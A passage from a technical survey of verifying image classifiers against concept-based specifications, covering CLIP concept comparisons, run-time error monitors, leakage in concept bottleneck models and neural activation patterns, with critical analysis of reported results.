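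They also checked CLIP itself as a classifier and found counterexamples in every case. The region for a class was a box centred on the average image vector, extending γ standard deviations in each direction along every coordinate, with γ equal to 0.25, 1 or 2. A rough calculation suggests that such boxes represent real images poorly. If the 512 coordinates vary independently and contribute equally to the difference between two concept scores, then a corner of the smallest box can shift all 512 contributions the same way by a quarter of a standard deviation. This moves the difference by 0.25 × √512, or about 5.7, of its own standard deviations, which hardly any image would do. Yet if the coordinates were also normally distributed, fewer than one image in a billion would lie inside even the largest box, because all 512 coordinates must fall within its limits. Real coordinates are correlated,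 so these figures are only indicative, but they show how a box can contain extreme combinations and still exclude most of the images it was meant to cover.

### A comparison of fixed directions

The linear program also shows what a proof of this kind depends on. Substituting z = Mh + d makes the lead of wheels over ears a linear function of the activations, m(h) = v·h + e, where v = Mᵀ(q_w − q_e) and e = d·(q_w − q_e). The lead of "truck" over another class j is also linear, t_j(h) = (a_truck − a_j)·h + (b_truck − b_j). By the duality theorem of linear programming, the property holds throughout the box exactly when there are weights λ_j ≥ 0 for which

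m(h) − Σ λ_j t_j(h) > 0 at every h in the box.

If such weights exist and "truck" is the top class, every t_j(h) is at least zero, so m(h) must be positive.

In an example with two activations and one other class, t(h) = h₁ − h₂ and m(h) = 2h₁ − h₂ − 0.4. The property fails over the box [0, 1] × [0, 1] because at (0.1, 0), "truck" leads by 0.1 but ears outweigh wheels by 0.2. It holds over the smaller box [0.5, 1] × [0, 1] because, with λ = 1, m(h) − t(h) = h₁ − 0.4, which is at least 0.1 there.

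Without a box, the property could hold only if v were exactly a combination of the nine vectors a_truck − a_j with nonnegative weights. Those vectors span at most nine of the 512 dimensions, and nothing in training makes a direction computed from captions lie in their span. A small box limits how much the contribution from the rest of v can vary, which helps explain why the properties hold only in small regions.

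The calculation doesn't involve the lower layers once the map and the box are given. The check establishes whether the direction for "truck" in the head agrees with the direction for "wheels rather than ears" over the box, but not whether the lower layers respond to wheels. As with Audi's network in fog, an error in those layers can affect both sides of the property, which then holds even though the prediction is wrong.

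In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) later produced this situation in the same classifier by making small deliberate changes to the pixels of every test image, which reduced the ResNet's accuracy to zero. For the changed images that it misclassified as trucks, most of the comparisons that should hold for trucks did hold. Hu and colleagues traced 93% of the errors in this experiment to the lower layers, using a method described below.

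### Evidence for the concept link

Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their verification is sound only relative to rep, so they validate rep statistically and leave out concepts that CLIP represents poorly. For each class, they measured how often the expected comparisons hold on test images. For trucks, the rates were consistently high except in comparisons involving "text", and CLIP's own vectors and the translated ones gave similar results. They expect the scores to improve as developers train larger models on more data.

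This validation is weaker than it looks because it relies on each image's class, not on what the image shows. Suppose the direction for "wheels" responded to vehicles in general. It would still respond more strongly than the direction for "ears" to nearly every truck and car, so it would pass. It would fail only on images where wheels and vehicles don't appear together, such as a truck with its wheels hidden. The property about trucks would then mean little more than that the classifier represents trucks as vehicles.

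Moayeri and colleagues tested the scores more directly, using RIVAL10's attribute labels for individual images. For 28 attributes and a larger ResNet, the average area under the ROC curve was 0.8, which means that a random image with the attribute scores higher than a random image without it about 80% of the time. Scores were most reliable for parts of objects and least reliable for colours, though none of the 18 attributes in Con_spec's test is a plain colour. In other tests, most networks recognised digits only slightly better than chance, and CLIP's text encoder often ignored negation. Putting the whole phrase "a road without pedestrians" into a caption for a specification would therefore be risky.

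Reliable scores for each concept would not guarantee reliable comparisons between concepts. The test by Moayeri and colleagues compares different images on one concept, whereas Con_spec compares two concepts on one image. If nearly all images had a higher cosine with the direction for "tail" than with the direction for "beak", "tail > beak" would hold regardless of what the image showed. Hu and colleagues found that "tail > beak" often holds for trucks, which have neither a tail nor a beak. They suggest that other contents of the images or dependencies between concepts may be responsible, but a constant difference between the two scores would have the same effect.

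Such differences may arise because CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy separate parts of the space. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, correct for this by subtracting the average image vector from the image vectors and the average text vector from the text vectors before comparing them. Mangal and colleagues use the uncorrected cosines.

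A Con_spec proof doesn't show whether the prediction depends on the concept. Wheels might outweigh ears whenever the classifier predicts "truck" even if the head relied entirely on the road in the background. To test for dependence, Canizales and colleagues erase concepts from the activations, for example by making the translated vector perpendicular to the concept directions, and then run the head again. A contrastive explanation is a set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction, and an abductive explanation is a set that preserves the prediction if kept, whatever else they erase. In both cases, no smaller part of the set is enough.

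Fully checking an abductive explanation would require trying every combination of the other concepts, and the vocabularies contain 150 to 300 concepts. Canizales and colleagues instead erase all the others at once and assume that, if the prediction stays the same, restoring any of them won't change it. When they tested this by restoring up to ten concepts, the prediction stayed the same in 53% to 99% of cases, depending on the classifier and the class. Their abductive explanations are therefore well-tested hypotheses at best. The contrastive explanations don't need this assumption. Some explanations also cast doubt on the concept directions. For satellite images that CLIP correctly classified as annual crops, one of the most common abductive explanations was the single concept "fairy".

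### Comparing concepts at run time

Because the properties hold only in small regions, Mangal and colleagues suggest checking them while the classifier is in use. Hu and colleagues developed this idea into a monitor, using the same ResNet, map and attributes. For each new image, the monitor evaluates all 18 × 18 comparisons between concepts and records the results as a grid of zeros and ones. Two reference grids are computed in advance for each class, one from images that the ResNet classified correctly and one from images that it wrongly assigned to the class. The monitor raises a warning if the new grid overlaps more with the grid from the misclassified images. It takes little computation because only the affine map has to run alongside the classifier, not CLIP itself.

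They tested the monitor on ordinary errors and on images altered by standard attacks, which search for small pixel changes that make a network err. The table gives results for three of the attacks, known as PGD, FGSM and FAB.

| Images to detect | Detected | Normal images without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Altered by PGD | 67.8% | 79.2% |
| Altered by FGSM | 74.0% | 94.3% |
| Altered by FAB | 68.3% | 95.0% |
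| Unaltered but misclassified | 16.3% | 95.1% |

The rates for altered images are probably somewhat optimistic, because Hu and colleagues chose the reference grids' cut-off to maximize detection accuracy. The monitor is of little use for ordinary errors. Among 1,000 unaltered images, the ResNet misclassifies about 33. The monitor would detect 5 of these and raise about 47 false warnings.

The paper's introduction gives a detection accuracy of about 80% for both kinds of error. For ordinary errors, the rates for individual classes range from 50% to 100%, which is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 16.3%, since an average can't be lower than every value in it. Each class rate is also based on only about four images, because the ResNet misclassified 163 test images and Hu and colleagues kept a quarter of them for this test.

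The same tools can help locate the source of an error. CLIP classified 145 of the 163 images correctly. For each of these, Hu and colleagues translated the ResNet's activations into CLIP's space and classified the result there. They attributed the error to the lower layers if this gave the wrong class (61 images) and to the head if it gave the right one (84 images). By this count, about 42% of the errors arise in the lower layers, which a Con_spec proof does not cover.

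The researchers tested the method by deliberately damaging the network. When they randomised some weights throughout the lower layers, the method attributed 4,271 errors to the lower layers and 405 to the head. When they damaged only the head, it attributed 4,571 to the head and 101 to the lower layers. It did much worse when they damaged only one block of the lower layers, attributing 3,064 errors to the undamaged head and 1,183 to the lower layers. The 42% figure is therefore uncertain and could be too low. The method also depends on CLIP, whose accuracy fell to 14.8% when they changed the brightness of the images.

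### Turning the words into a pixel region

*Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) also starts from ordinary language, but its specifications don't refer to activations. An example is "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded." A language model extracts the object ("beak") and the operation ("occlude"). Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects from a description, then draws a rectangle around the beak in a given photograph. After the user approves the rectangle, the program writes a standard query to check whether any change to the pixels inside it can change the classifier's prediction. An existing verifier can process the query without modification.

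A rectangle on the image marks where the concept appears, and a person can inspect it before the verifier runs. This is much easier than judging whether a direction in 512 dimensions stands for "wheels". But the rectangle is often wrong. On photographs of birds, the language models identified the object correctly in 85% to 98% of requests, whereas Grounding DINO located it correctly in at most 55% of cases with any one setting. In 83% of cases, at least one of the four settings tested gave a correct location, but to reach that figure in practice, someone would have to look at the alternatives and choose the right one. If the user approves a rectangle that covers sky instead of the beak, the verifier may correctly prove that changes to that patch of sky don't affect the prediction, but the proof doesn't cover changes to the beak.

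The two methods also cover different properties. Elboher and colleagues can specify where an image may change, but each query concerns one photograph, so they can't express a condition such as "whenever the image shows wheels". As with specification networks, the verifier must analyse the whole classifier from the pixels up, but it also checks the lower layers and returns counterexamples that a person can look at. Elboher and colleagues measured the accuracy of the language models and Grounding DINO, but they don't report how many of the resulting queries a verifier could prove.

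## Concept bottleneck models: properties over a layer of named concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, one layer consists of scores for named concepts, and the head computes the label from those scores alone. A rule that connects concepts to labels is therefore a rule about the head's inputs and outputs, and the head is usually small enough to verify in full. By contrast, researchers add probes and caption directions to a network that is already trained, so its head may ignore what they detect.

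### The architecture

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues take an ordinary image network, resize one layer to have one unit per concept, and train each unit to predict its concept. The lower layers, g, turn an image x into a vector c of concept scores, and the head, k, turns c into a label. One of their two tests uses CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. In that test, g predicts 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and k is a single linear layer.

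*Concept Bottleneck Models* compares three ways to train the concept predictor g and the label predictor k. In independent training, k learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, g learns first and k then learns from its scores. Joint training minimises the label loss plus λ times the concept losses, so the label loss also trains g. The species classification error was 24.0% with independent training, 24.3% with sequential and 19.9% with joint, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. The concept scores were wrong about 3% of the time, while linear probes on the ordinary network were wrong 9% of the time. This lower concept error is a good reason to build the concepts in if they are known before training.

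These error rates depend on how Koh and colleagues labelled the birds. Because individual annotations were noisy, they took a majority vote for each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every photograph of a crow gets the label "black wings", even if the wings are hidden.

### Checking a rule on the head

In a bottleneck version of the ten-class problem from the previous section, one rule could be that wheels and metal imply a truck or a car. Suppose the concept scores are probabilities, and a concept counts as present if its score is at least 0.5. A counterexample is then a vector c in which "wheels" and "metal" both score at least 0.5, but k scores some other class at least as high as both "truck" and "car". If k is linear, checking the rule takes one small linear program for each of the eight other classes.

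Suppose that the score for "car" exceeds the score for "plane" by 1.5 + 2·wheels − 4·wings. With wheels at 0.5 and wings at 1, the difference is −1.5, so "car" trails "plane". If "truck" also trails "plane" there, the verifier returns a counterexample. This counterexample makes sense because planes also have wheels and metal. If we add the condition that the wings score is at most 0.5, "car" leads by at least 1.5 + 1 − 2 = 0.5, so "plane" cannot win.

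Every possible image gives scores between 0 and 1, so such a proof needs neither a region built from training activations nor a run-time monitor. In the sequential and joint bird models, however, the head takes the raw scores before they are converted to probabilities. These have no fixed limits, so a proof might need to set some. Because the head's only input is the scores, the proof also settles whether the prediction depends on them, which the comparisons between caption directions left open.

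Some variants give up this advantage by adding a direct path from the image to the head. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) writes such a head as a function of c and an additional vector ψ(x) that concept labels do not constrain. The verifier must then prove the rule for every value ψ(x) could take, or analyse the layers that compute ψ(x).

### How a score can carry more than its concept

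Suppose cars and trucks both have wheels and no other concept in the layer separates them. The lower layers give every car a wheels score of 0.8 and every truck a score of 0.9. Both scores correctly indicate that wheels are present, but the head can output "truck" above 0.85 and "car" below it. Researchers call it leakage when concept scores carry information other than whether the concept is present.

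Joint training favors the leak because it can lower the label loss by far more than it raises the weighted concept loss. For a concept that is present, the usual loss is −ln of the score, which is 0.105 for 0.9 and 0.223 for 0.8. Lowering the cars' score from 0.9 to 0.8 therefore adds 0.118 to the concept loss. Koh and colleagues set λ, the weight on the concept loss, to 0.01 for the birds, and at that setting the change adds only about 0.001 to the total loss. A head that could not distinguish cars from trucks would have a label loss of ln 2, or 0.69, and the leak can remove nearly all of it.

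The rule about wheels and metal still holds, since its proof covers every wheels score from 0.5 to 1. But a verifier could also prove that this head never outputs "car" when the wheels score is 0.9 or more. This is true of the scores, but it would be absurd to read it as saying that nothing with wheels is classified as a car. Correcting a score by hand can also cause an error. If someone confirms that a car in a photograph has wheels and sets the wheels score to 1, the prediction changes to "truck". So the proof remains valid despite leakage, but we can no longer justify reading "wheels score" as "wheels".

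Koh and colleagues saw slight evidence of this in their other test, which graded arthritis from knee X-rays. When they trained a joint model with a very low λ and then replaced its concept scores with the true values, the error rose slightly. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) describe the same trade-off, in which training the head on predicted probabilities improves the labels but corrupts the concepts and makes corrections less effective.

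### Experiments on leakage

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu and colleagues found that jointly trained models encode more than their concepts. They suggested training g without reference to the labels. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that models trained this way can still encode more than their concepts. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, trained g to score "is a 4" and "is a 5", and only then trained a head to decide from those two scores whether the digit was odd or even. Since both concepts are absent from every image, their true values carry no information about parity, and accuracy should be 50%, but it was 69%. The score for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits, and that distance differs between,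 for example, a 1 and a 6.

Leakage gets worse when the layer lacks a concept that the label depends on. In a second experiment, the label was positive if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the layer had units for only two of them. The true values of those two determine the label when they have the same sign. Otherwise the label is equally likely to be positive or negative, so accuracy based on those values alone can't exceed 75%. The jointly trained model exceeded 90%, and each of its two scores partly predicted the missing third quantity.

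High concept accuracy doesn't rule out any of this. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a score for "young" that also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict "male".

The bird dataset shows how large the effect can be on photographs. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained classifiers on the attributes that annotators had recorded for each image, without the image itself. The best classifier named the species correctly 37.5% of the time, while a bottleneck model trained on the same annotations reached 58.2%. Accuracy from the attributes alone could exceed 37.5%, because each image had only one annotator, some labels are wrong, and a network may pick up gradations that a yes-or-no label omits. Still, something other than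 the recorded attributes probably accounts for much of the 20-point gap.

They also audited concept embedding models, a popular variant in which the head receives a whole vector for each concept but users see only a score. These models reached 67.5%, while a linear classifier given only the visible scores reached 52.2%. A rule checked over the visible scores would not describe how such a model computes the label.

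Several groups have tried to express leakage as a single number, commonly the information that a predicted concept carries about the label minus the information that its true value carries. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested a measure of this kind on synthetic data and found that the result depends partly on the classifier used to estimate the information. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.002 for a design called ECBM, each from one training run. ECBM's score is misleading because a low score is reassuring only if the label is predicted through the concept layer, and ECBM predicts it from the image instead.

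*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a more direct test, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones. If the head uses what the concepts mean, accuracy should not fall. Accuracy rose for three kinds of model, including one that passes only 0s and 1s to the head. It fell sharply for label-free models, which take their concepts from networks such as CLIP instead of human labels.

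### Rounding the scores to 0 or 1

One remedy is to round each score before it reaches the head. Scores of 0.8 and 0.9 both become 1, so the head can no longer use the difference to separate cars from trucks. This works when leakage comes only from such differences. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes synthetic datasets whose concepts contain no information about the label. Unrounded scores still gave high accuracy, but rounding reduced it to about 50%, which is chance level.

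Saralajew and colleagues measured the cost on birds by fitting linear classifiers to a bottleneck's scores before and after rounding:

| Concept labels used in training | Original scores | Rounded scores |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded for each image | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| One set per species | 69.0% | 68.5% |

Rounding loses about five points in the first row and almost none in the second. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that a rounded model also can't recover from a wrong concept unless someone corrects it, because the head receives the same input for a score of 0.51 as for a score of 0.99.

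The worrying case is the second row, where each species has one set of labels and therefore its own pattern of 112 zeros and ones. The lower layers can recognise the species from any cue and output its pattern, and the head then only has to match the pattern to the species. Rounding doesn't prevent this. The models matched the species labels on about 95% of image–concept pairs, although those labels agree with what annotators saw in the individual images on only 82%. To score that high, a model must often mark attributes as present when they aren't visible in the image.

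To find where the scores come from, Saralajew and colleagues built a version that computes each one from a single small patch of the image. They then blurred the part of the bird that each concept describes. On a scale from −1 to 1, scores for concepts about the bird's head fell by 0.755, but scores for concepts about other parts fell by only 0.135. Many of the scores for bodies, wings and tails came from the bird's head, which is a good guide to its species. A proved rule that a certain beak and wing imply a certain species may therefore be circular, because the network may have recognised the species first and inferred the beak and wing from it.

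Even meaningless concepts leak information about the class after rounding if there are enough of them. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random flat boundaries through the space of digit images and defined a "concept" as being on one side of a boundary. With 100 of these concepts, a classifier told odd digits from even ones with 92% accuracy using the unrounded scores and 78% using the rounded ones. A hundred yes-or-no answers locate an image quite precisely, whatever the questions are. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) gives a related mathematical result for unrounded scores. If a linear classifier can separate the classes using d activations, it can very probably still do so using scores for random concepts once there are on the order of d of them.

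*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that some leakage is acceptable, because a strictly leak-free model loses accuracy whenever the list of concepts is incomplete. This is a fair argument for prediction but a much weaker one for specifications, because the number that stands for "wheels" in the rule also carries the extra information.

### Concept scores when the image changes

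If a slight change to a photograph pushes the wheels score below 0.5, the rule no longer restricts the label, as with the bends that the characterizer missed.

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studStudies how two kinds of image change affect scores and labels. The images came from networks that take a vector of random numbers as input and have an internal layer of concepts. For a geometric change, the researchers added noise of length ε to the vector, which alters the image smoothly. For a semantic change, they switched a chosen number of concepts on or off before the network produced the image. They compared an ordinary classifier with a bottleneck model built on the same lower layers. The table shows how often the predicted label changed.

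| Change | Birds, ordinary | Birds, bottleneck | RIVAL10, ordinary | RIVAL10, bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, ε = 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise, ε = 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 concept switched | 42.7% | 45.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 concepts switched | 77.7% | 80.1% | 0.72% | 0.73% |
| 10 concepts switched | 90.0% | 90.4% | 6.22% | 6.13% |

The bottleneck did not make predictions more stable here. On birds, the bottleneck model was slightly less stable throughout, though only the difference at five switched concepts remained significant after correction for multiple tests. On RIVAL10, the dataset with trucks and cars, both models' predictions hardly ever changed. A changed label isn't always an error, because a bird with a different wing colour may belong to a different species.

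For specifications, the movement of the scores matters more than the label. On birds, the vector of concept scores moved an average distance of 1.28 at the smallest noise level and 4.84 at the largest. This distance tracked label changes better than the number of concepts changed in the generator did. We would expect this if the head responds to the size of the scores as well as to which side of a threshold they are on, but Zhang and colleagues did not test for leakage. The distance also does not show whether each score moved in the right direction.

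The study also computed certificates by randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a vote. If one class wins clearly enough, then with 95% confidence no alteration below a calculated size can change the outcome of the vote. For noise on bird images, the ordinary classifier generally had larger certified sizes than the bottleneck model. The certificates cover the label but not the concept scores, so they don't establish that a rule's condition still holds when the input is altered. All the images were artificial, and the bottleneck was attached to an already trained network, so a model trained with its concepts from the start might behave differently.

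### Searching for images that break a rule

When the proof of a rule fails, or the network has only probes and no bottleneck, one can search for an image that breaks the rule. Dankworth and Schwalbe propose attacking rules instead of labels by turning each rule into a number that such a search can reduce. In one of the fuzzy logics they consider, "and" becomes multiplication and "not" becomes subtraction from 1. If "red" scores 0.9, "octagonal" 0.8 and "stop sign" 0.3, then "red and octagonal" has the value 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the rule that a red octagon is a stop sign has the value 1 − 0.72 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.496. This number varies smoothly with the scores, so standard attack methods can adjust the pixels to lower it.

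The search can find failures that checking only the labels would miss. For example, if the rule is that a stop sign must be octagonal, the search might return an image that the network still labels "stop sign" even though the octagon score has dropped sharply.

Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that ordinary attacks are a special case of theirs. They also prove that the outputs that break "red and octagonal imply stop sign" are a subset of the outputs that lack "stop sign", and they expect this smaller search space to save computation. That doesn't follow from the theorem, because a smaller set can be harder to reach. The smallest pixel change that breaks the rule is at least as large as the smallest one that removes the label. Dankworth and Schwalbe also expect the images found this way to be especially useful for retraining, but had not yet tested this. They acknowledge that retraining changes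 the lower layers, so probes fitted beforehand may stop detecting their concepts.

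## Neural activation patterns as specifications

Probes, caption directions and bottleneck units each stand for a named concept, and each can misrepresent it. The specifications in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2023) instead list neurons that must be active and neurons that must be inactive, without naming a concept. A verifier checks that every input with those activations gets a particular label.

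### The pattern and the query

The networks use ReLU units. A unit is active for an input if its weighted sum is positive, and inactive otherwise. A neural activation pattern is a pair (A, D) of sets of neurons with no member in common. An input follows the pattern if it activates every neuron in A and no neuron in D. Neurons outside both sets may do anything. If f_i(x) is the score for label i, the specification is

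for every x that follows (A, D) and every label j ≠ i, f_i(x) > f_j(x).

A network small enough to check by hand comes from Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, where specifications of this kind originated. It has two inputs and four neurons:

- a = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ + x₂) in the first layer,
- c = max(0, 0.5a − 0.2b) and d = max(0, −0.5a + 0.1b) in the second.

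Class 1 scores c − d and class 2 scores d − c. When a is active and b is inactive, b = 0, so c = 0.5a > 0 and d = 0. Class 1 therefore wins for every input that follows this pattern. These inputs fill the unbounded wedge where x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, whereas a region around a single input is a small box.

Patterns also simplify verification. An active ReLU passes its input on unchanged and an inactive one outputs zero, so the verifier can treat a ReLU as linear once the pattern fixes its status. In one of the digit classifiers below, the pattern for the digit 1 fixes 745 of 1,024 neurons, leaving 279 that the verifier may have to consider as both active and inactive.

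### Mining a pattern from data

To find a pattern for a label, Geng and colleagues run the training images with that label through the network and count how often each neuron is active. A neuron joins A if it is active for at least a share δ of the images, and D if it is active for at most 1 − δ. With δ = 1, only neurons that behave the same way on every image get in. Lowering δ to 0.99 lets in neurons with a few exceptions, so the pattern gets longer and fewer inputs follow it. (The paper calls δ a relaxing factor, which is confusing, because a lower δ makes the pattern stricter.)

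The paper's definition requires a share δ of the images to follow the whole pattern, but the algorithm checks one neuron at a time, and the exceptions add up. If three neurons each have one exception among 100 images, and the exceptions are different images, only 97 follow all three. With hundreds of neurons the loss is large. These are the totals for the 10,000 test images of handwritten digits in MNIST:

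| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 97.5% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 78.2% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 29.2% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 7.8% | 0 |

### Coverage of unseen digits

For the digit 1, the pattern with δ = 1 is too loose. Even among images close to one particular 1, the verifier found some that follow the pattern but that the network labels 0, 2, 8 or 9. With δ = 0.99, the verifier proved that no possible pixel array that follows the pattern gets any of the nine wrong labels. This stricter pattern holds for 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 (84%).

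Regions around single training images cover none of the test images. Verifiers usually measure distance by the largest change in any one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. One test image of the digit 1 lies 0.53 from the nearest training image, but a misclassified image lies only 0.2 from that training image. Any region around the training image that a verifier can prove correct must therefore have a radius below 0.2, which excludes the test image. This is partly due to the distance measure, since moving a pen stroke sideways by one pixel can put two nearly identical digits almost the maximum distance apart.

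The 84% is the best result among the ten digits. For the others, 71% to 82% of test images follow the pattern. The 2023 paper reports the proof over all inputs only for the digit 1. It also reports proofs that no input follows the patterns of two different digits at δ = 0.99. At δ = 1, the researchers could construct an input that follows both patterns for any pair of digits.

### The tenfold bound on CIFAR-10

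For colour photographs, Geng and colleagues combine a pattern with a region around an image. They took seven cases from the 2021 verification competition in which a small change to a CIFAR-10 photograph was already known to produce a wrong label. They then checked whether any input near the photograph that follows the pattern for its label still gets a wrong label. With δ = 0.9, the verifier ruled this out in six cases for changes of up to 0.012 per pixel, and in three for changes of up to 0.12. They report this as a tenfold increase in the verifiable bound.

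The pattern only excludes the misclassified images from the proof. The network still misclassifies them and is no more robust than before. Each proof also checks only one wrong label, the next one in the dataset's numbering, and leaves eight others unchecked. The paper gives no coverage figures for CIFAR-10, but coverage may well be low, since the digit patterns covered only 7.8% of test images at δ = 0.9. The query does not require the photograph itself to follow the pattern, so the property is trivially true if neither the photograph nor any input near it does.

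### Removing neurons the proof doesn't need

Many neurons in a mined pattern contribute nothing to the proof. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) remove one neuron at a time and rerun the verifier, putting the neuron back if the proof fails. Removing a condition can only add inputs to the region, so a neuron that was necessary once remains necessary after later removals, and one pass through the neurons is enough.

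On a digit classifier with four layers of 256 neurons, the results for three digits were:

| Digit | Neurons before | Neurons after | Test images covered before | Test images covered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 | 480 | 71.5% | 98.8% |
| 1 | 745 | 491 | 70.1% | 98.6% |
| 4 | 712 | 506 | 75.2% | 97.5% |

The gain is probably smaller than it looks. The starting patterns come from the 2023 method with the same δ, but their coverage for the digit 1 is 70% in the 2024 paper and 84% in the earlier one. From 84%, the improvement is about 14 points instead of 28. The 2024 paper also accepts two kinds of proof, one over all inputs that follow a pattern and one over only those that also lie near a reference image. The coverage figures count test images that follow the pattern, but these images are verified only if the proof covers all inputs that follow it.

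A pattern is "minimal" here if no single neuron can be removed from it, though a shorter pattern may exist. Removing neurons in a different order can give a different pattern. The verifier had five minutes per attempt, and a neuron stayed in the pattern whenever time ran out, so some of the remaining neurons may be unnecessary.

The procedure needs one verifier call per neuron, which comes to 751 calls for the digit 0. A faster variant, which drops random groups of neurons, needed 33 calls for that digit and ended with 532 neurons and 93.0% coverage. Geng and colleagues also estimate that the minimal patterns enclose a volume 10⁶ to 10⁹ times larger. The coverage of test images is easier to interpret than this ratio, because a digit image has 784 pixels, and making a 784-dimensional box about 2.4% longer on every side multiplies its volume by 10⁸.

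For VGG-19, a large image classifier, no verifier could check the patterns. The researchers instead guessed which neurons mattered by comparing activations on ordinary and attacked images. They then made 100 misclassified versions of each image in a test sample, and none followed the pattern of the original class. This result is encouraging for using the patterns as a monitor, but the test used only two known attacks, and each pattern covered only about 40% of its class's training images.

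Widening a pattern eventually makes it uninformative. The widest condition that guarantees the label "1" is that the network outputs "1", and every network satisfies a specification with that condition. Coverage close to 100% is therefore useful only if the pattern constrains activations well before the output.

### Property inference on aircraft and digits

Neural networks learn from examples, usually without written requirements, so Gopinath and colleagues tried to recover requirements from the trained network. For each sample input, they recorded which neurons in one layer were active and whether the output had some desired property. They then trained a decision tree, which tests one neuron at a time, to predict the property from those activations. Each path through the tree is a candidate pattern. They discarded paths that led to mixed outcomes and passed promising ones to a verifier,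 adding neurons to the pattern when a proof failed.

In one network from ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance benchmark, an activation pattern in the fifth layer predicts the advisory "clear of conflict", and 109,417 of 384,221 sample inputs match the pattern. The verifier could prove this prediction only after two rounds of added conditions narrowed the pattern, so the proof may not cover all 109,417 inputs.

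The pattern was still useful as an intermediate step in proving that the advisory is "clear of conflict" whenever the aircraft's measurements lie in a set P. One can prove that every input in P follows the pattern, and separately that every input following the pattern gets the advisory. For one such property, the two proofs took 2 and 5 minutes, while a direct proof took 31 minutes. The finished theorem is about distances, angles and speeds, and the pattern doesn't appear in it, so nobody needs to know what the pattern means. However, the pattern had to constrain 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. For two other properties, no single pattern covered all the relevant sample inputs (in one case, the pattern covered 5,276 of 7,618), and the proofs had to be split up further.

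*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes the current version of the tool, which also allows thresholds other than zero. On a small digit classifier, the tool found a rule for the digit 5 that covers 78% of the test images it should, and the verifier proved the rule in 15 seconds over a box around the supporting training data. But the rule's layer has ten neurons, which are apparently the ten class scores. The rule requires the score for 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and limits eight of the other nine scores to 1,778.3 or less. The rule itself therefore guarantees that 5 scores higher than those eight digits, and the verifier was needed only for the digit 9. A rule for the digit 2 in the previous layer was harder to prove. The proof succeeded against six of the nine wrong labels and timed out on the other three, after 20 minutes in total. Rules closer to the output are easier to prove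 but establish less, which is the same problem as with very wide patterns.

### When the pattern gets a name

Both a pattern and the label the network outputs have exact definitions, so the proof needs no link to a concept. For Audi's network, by contrast, even the condition was meant to represent something on the road.

The proof still doesn't show that an image following the pattern for 7 is an image of a seven. At δ = 0.99, 809 test images of sevens follow the pattern, as do two images of other digits. Another 219 sevens don't follow it, a miss rate of 21%. These figures are good, but they are test results for MNIST images. The proof covers every pixel array that follows the pattern, including noise, and shows only that the network labels each one 7.

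Geng and colleagues suggest that their pattern for the digit 1 is, to some extent, a "machine-checkable definition" of that digit. They show test images that follow one digit's pattern (with δ = 1) but are labelled as another digit, and argue that the labels are wrong. Some of the labels may be wrong, but a person has to look at each image to decide. If every disagreement is treated as a labelling error, no test can show that the definition is wrong.

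Feature-guided analysis, which Gopinath, Mangal and others introduced in 2023, ties the rules to features that people can understand. As Gopinath and colleagues summarise it, the decision tree predicts such a feature instead of the network's output. One could train it on images labelled for right-hand bends and get a list of neuron conditions for "the road bends right". The network doesn't compute that conclusion anywhere, so a verifier has nothing to check it against. The rule is a probe in the form of a decision tree. Like the characterizer, it can serve as the condition in a specification, and the guarantee then depends on its miss rate.

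Such rules can fit the training data perfectly and still fail on new images. Gopinath and colleagues used the tool to find rules that predict whether CLIP classifies cars and trucks correctly. Whether a classification is correct depends on human labels, so this conclusion, too, lies outside the network. There were 497 images, each with 263,168 activations. Both rules in the paper are right every time on the training data because the tool discards any rule with an exception there. On test images, the rule for "correct" was right 67% of the time and the rule for "incorrect" 36%.

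The paper's numbers suggest that these rules lack the potential Gopinath and colleagues see in them. Judging from those numbers, the test set had 100 correctly classified images and 49 misclassified ones, so calling every image "correct" would be right 67% of the time, and calling every image "incorrect" would be right 33% of the time. Each image has over 500 activations, so a tree can almost always find a few that happen to separate the training examples.

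## Verifying a region of harmful activations in guardrail classifiers

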